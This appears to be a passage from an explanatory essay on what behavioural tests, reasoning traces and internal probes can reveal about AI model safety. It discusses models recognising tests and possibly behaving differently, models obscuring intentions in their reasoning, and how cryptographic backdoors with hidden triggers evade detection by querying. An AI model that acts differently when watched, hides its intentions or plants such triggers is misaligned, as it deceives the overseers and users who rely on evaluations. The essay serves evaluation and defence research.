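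This is a better measure than counting remarks, provided the tools read the network correctly. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The awareness behind the 43% figure could have made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is, more dangerous, or some of each. Anthropic has published evidence on the formula's first bracket but very little on the second.

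Researchers can estimate the second bracket by altering a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, then rerunning the test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the problem, lists this as one remedy, along with limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. The rerun could be hard to interpret, because in the Qwen3 results compliance rates were very different when the model suspected a safety test and when it suspected a capability test. If the alteration removed one suspicion more than the other, the change in the score would partly reflect the new mix of suspicions. Keeping models ignorant of evaluations will also get harder as more papers and incident reports describe them.

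The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests and in production, and OpenAI has started to track this gap. Past gaps are at best a rough guide to the next model's gap. If a developer had added 24 points, the middle of the range in the warnings study, to a new model's test score, the forecast could have been wrong by almost 14 points in either direction, even if the new gap fell within the old range. The check also requires comparable decisions in real use. Agents encounter warnings often enough in ordinary coding work to make the comparison possible, but there may be no real cases of the most dangerous decisions.

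## What can be known from behaviour alone

When a system has never faced a dangerous decision in real use, developers have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in other situations. For most risk metrics, testers treat the system as a black box, sending it inputs and judging its outputs. Critics argue that no amount of such testing can establish that a system is safe.

### Systems that agree on every test

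A pharmacy's chatbot could answer a million test questions correctly and still recommend a fatal dose when a customer mentions one rare combination of drugs. Its test results would be identical to those of a chatbot without this flaw. More tests would help, but they can't cover every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-word prompts, most of them nonsense, and a billion tests would cover one in 10⁹¹ of them.

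Ordinary training can also produce differences that a test misses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models scored about equally on new data from the same source as their training data, but their behaviour varied on stress tests, such as altering the inputs or breaking down results by group of people. The training data and the test score did not determine which of many models with similar scores the training would produce.

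Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained on those images would probably rely on the ink too, so one model's failures would help predict the others'. With underspecification, two models trained in the same way can fail differently. Even if the pharmacy retrains its chatbot and gets the same 0.2% failure rate, the old version's good record with customers may not carry over.

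A developer can look for this problem by training several copies of a model and comparing them on stress tests. Where the copies behave differently, the original test did not establish how the model would behave. But training several copies of a leading model would be extremely expensive, and the comparison would miss any fault that all the copies share.

### Lower bounds on capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that their way of eliciting the ability did not work.

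In a test of finding and exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5%. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed attempts to make a model do something don't prove that it can't, but they are still evidence. If skilled testers spend months training a model to do something and it still can't, a customer with a chat window is unlikely to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for deliberate misuse. Testers need only find what attackers could find, and they can give themselves an advantage, such as a copy of the model without safety training. Testers lose that advantage if someone steals the model.

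The argument is stronger for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester thought to look for. Testing its propensities has a similar limitation. A honeypot can expose a model that misbehaves, but good behaviour in one could mean either that the model is trustworthy or that it recognised the test.

### What a reassuring result assumes

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out what has to be true before a poor test score can show that an existing model is safe:

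- The testers have considered every important route to harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. ExploitGym, for example, scored agents one at a time, which left out a route to harm. A test of whether novices can grow cells would poorly predict the risk from an attacker who can hire a laboratory technician.

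Predicting that the *next* model will be safe requires seven assumptions. Three are versions of those above. The other four are that milder warning abilities appear before the dangerous ones, that the gap between them is long enough for testers to notice, that testers track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two abilities could arrive together if the same change in training produces both.

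They want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development when the justification is inadequate. Even someone who thinks a halt would be excessive can use the list, because it breaks "the model passed" into separate claims that outsiders can dispute.

### A trigger that querying cannot find

Someone may also deliberately hide a failure from testers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret trigger. It can then sell applicants a tiny change to their form, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

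The construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The doctored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. It almost never is, and the model then gives its normal answer. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the doctored and original models differ.

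Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, someone can plant a backdoor in a model trained by any procedure, and no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the model. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor would not help the model's user produce new ones. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

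If the trigger were a random 128-bit code, a tester who had tried a billion codes a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding it.

This theorem concerns testers who can only query the model. Someone who examined its weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce a working trigger. A second theorem covers a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and training data, assuming that certain mathematical problems about lattices are hard. However, it applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, trained by a particular method. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), later work extended such backdoors to some language models, but the constructions are far from practical.

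Instead of searching for the trigger, a defender could check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game. The attacker must make the backdoor work for a trigger chosen at random, and the defender must tell a triggered input from an ordinary one. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

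1 − c · d · ε

where ε is the share of inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original, d measures how flexible that type of model is, and c is a constant. If the formula gives less than one half, the defender can do as well by guessing. A very flexible model can contain an exception almost anywhere, so the defender wins reliably only if the exceptions are extremely rare. With realistic computing power the defender can still protect some simple models, such as small decision trees, but under strong cryptographic assumptions there is no efficient defence that works for all models of practical size.

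*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) reports a more encouraging result about backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples, which is how most published attacks on language models work. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model the hidden rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by repeating the attacker's training. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker couldn't install any rule that the defender couldn't learn.

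The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and may get them only after an attack. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper does.

A cryptographic trigger would barely affect the pharmacy's ordinary failure rate, because customers would almost never type a valid signature by accident. The danger comes from whoever holds the key, and testing the chatbot cannot reveal when that person will use it.

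### Predicting without knowing the mechanism

Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that people often make good predictions about opaque things. Actuaries forecast how many policyholders will die next year without knowing what will kill each one. Drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because controlled trials have shown what they do. Trials are needed even when the mechanism seems clear, since many drugs with a convincing account of how they should work prove useless or harmful.

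The mathematics supports this reply. If n test conversations are independent draws from the same source as the real ones, then by a result called Hoeffding's inequality

P(|test rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 conversations, the chance that the estimate is off by more than 1.4 percentage points is at most 4%. This limit doesn't depend on how the chatbot works, so it is the same for a lookup table and a trillion-parameter network.

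Zhou and colleagues argue that users need to know where a system works rather than why. A passenger can decide whether to trust a self-driving car by checking the weather and the road, and the operator can refuse any journey whose predicted risk is too high. A system can also be predictable without being accurate. Their example is a program that sorts complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one, so anyone can predict with certainty that its next answer will be wrong.

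All of this depends on future cases being drawn in the same way as past ones. Suppose 1% of next year's conversations are of a kind that the pharmacy's test never included. If the chatbot fails in all of them, its overall failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, even if the original test was flawless. The chatbot must also respond to a real conversation as it would to the same one in a test, which it may not do if it recognises the test.

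Actuaries and drug regulators face this problem too, but they have protections that AI developers often lack. Insurers can raise prices each year, exclude losses from war and hold reserves for bad years. Regulators limit who may take a drug and at what dose, and keep collecting reports after approval. Their subject matter is also more stable. People will respond to a drug next year much as trial participants did, whereas a developer may replace its model within months, and its customers may use the new one for different work.

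### Which forecasts meet the condition

A ranking of AI systems can still hold when the cases they handle change somewhat. If customers start asking harder questions, chatbots A and B will probably both do worse, and the better one will usually stay ahead. The ranking becomes unreliable when the new questions affect one chatbot much more than the other, which can happen with models that scored the same on the original test.

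A forecast of whether the error rate will rise or fall is less robust, because a change in customers can outweigh a change in the chatbot. Suppose B halves the error rate on dose questions from 2% to 1%, but the share of conversations about doses rises from 10% to 30%. The share of all conversations with a dose error then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, even though B did better on every dose question the pharmacy tested.

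Estimates of failure rates depend most directly on the assumption that future conversations will resemble those already observed, because a change in the mix of conversations can change the rate. This assumption is most plausible for a common failure over the next few weeks, with the same customers and tools. It becomes less plausible with each month and each new feature.

Rare accidents may follow the same pattern as past cases, but a test contains too few of them for the developer to learn much. Attacks are different because attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. Similarly, a fire insurer can use past records to predict accidental fires, but those records would predict arson poorly once criminals found a way to profit from it.

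For new kinds of failure, the condition holds only if the failure already occurs in the traffic that testers sample but has been too rare for anyone to notice. A broader search could then find it. But if a failure requires a tool that the system does not yet have, there are no past cases to draw on.

### Grading with and without the reasoning

Developers can often read a model's written reasoning, or reasoning trace, as well as its final answer.

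Williams and colleagues tested how much reasoning traces improved their forecasts. They had three GPT-5 models reply to WildChat conversations, then graded the replies for misaligned behaviour with and without the traces. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with the traces and 3.1 without them. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, errors of that size would mean forecasting 4 or 25 with the traces, and about 3 or 31 without them.

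The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115 on the formal measure of error), so the traces may have added little or nothing, but the test was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. It also used public chats, which contain little of the tool use where a hidden intention might matter most. Williams and colleagues expect the value of the traces to vary between behaviours.

The production rates being predicted came from graders that could read the reasoning traces, so the experiment could not measure how many failures leave no sign in either the answer or the reasoning trace.

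Such failures may become more common. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps in their reasoning or learn to obscure their intentions. A forecast could then miss these failures and still appear accurate.

### Probes of internal activity

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them. A typical linear probe calculates

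P = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The researchers choose w and b using examples for which they already know the answer.

A probe can find knowledge that a model's answers don't show. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were, but the model answered yes to all 1,200, which suggested that it couldn't tell the difference. Probes picked out the valid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5. They still scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusions used exactly the same words as the valid ones. The model could distinguish the two, but its threshold for answering yes was in effect far too low, so a capability test based on its answers would have badly underestimated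 it.

That experiment used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and a task designed to separate knowledge from behaviour. For ordinary text generation, Villuri and colleagues could reproduce published probe results using visible features of the answers and simple labelling rules, without access to the model's internals. In those cases, the probe may have detected only what a reader could already see in the answers.

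Probes can also predict whether a model will succeed before it writes anything, according to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026). The prediction is weaker when the model reasons at length. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a more complex probe 0.76, so some of the signal was still there but the linear probe captured less of it. The result for long reasoning is probably more relevant, since most leading models now work that way.

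A probe can detect that something has gone wrong inside a model and still fail to predict a bad answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models chains of arithmetic with errors in the earlier steps. Probes detected the errors almost perfectly but did not usefully predict whether the final answer would be right. The researchers had predicted that an error signal lasting through several steps would identify the failures, but it didn't. They also tried two ways of intervening when the probe flagged an error, and these spoiled correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones.

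A probe may find a signal that has little influence on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes on 35 open models distinguished tests from deployment with an AUROC of up to 0.86. But altering the activations of three models in the direction associated with that distinction barely changed their behaviour. The alteration was made at only one layer of each network, so a broader one might have had more effect.

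Results also vary between models. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes probes that try to predict when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. On Apertus and Llama, the probes gave warning before more than half of the loops. On Mistral, most warnings came after the loop had begun, when anyone reading the output could see it. The false-alarm rate was 4.5% to 5.6% on the main test and below 1% on text from new sources. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if loops were very rare.

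These probes also depend on future cases resembling past ones, because researchers fit them to past examples. Earlier work cited in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true could fail even when a statement was simply negated. The probes may have learned features that merely accompanied truth in the training examples, as the skin-cancer model relied on ink.

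Before paying for a probe, the pharmacy should therefore compare it with a classifier that uses only the text of the conversation, testing both on questions about drugs absent from their training data. If the probe catches no more wrong doses at the same false-alarm rate, access to the model's internals has not improved detection. If it catches more, the pharmacy will have to repeat the comparison when it changes models, because the same activations may mean something different in the new one.
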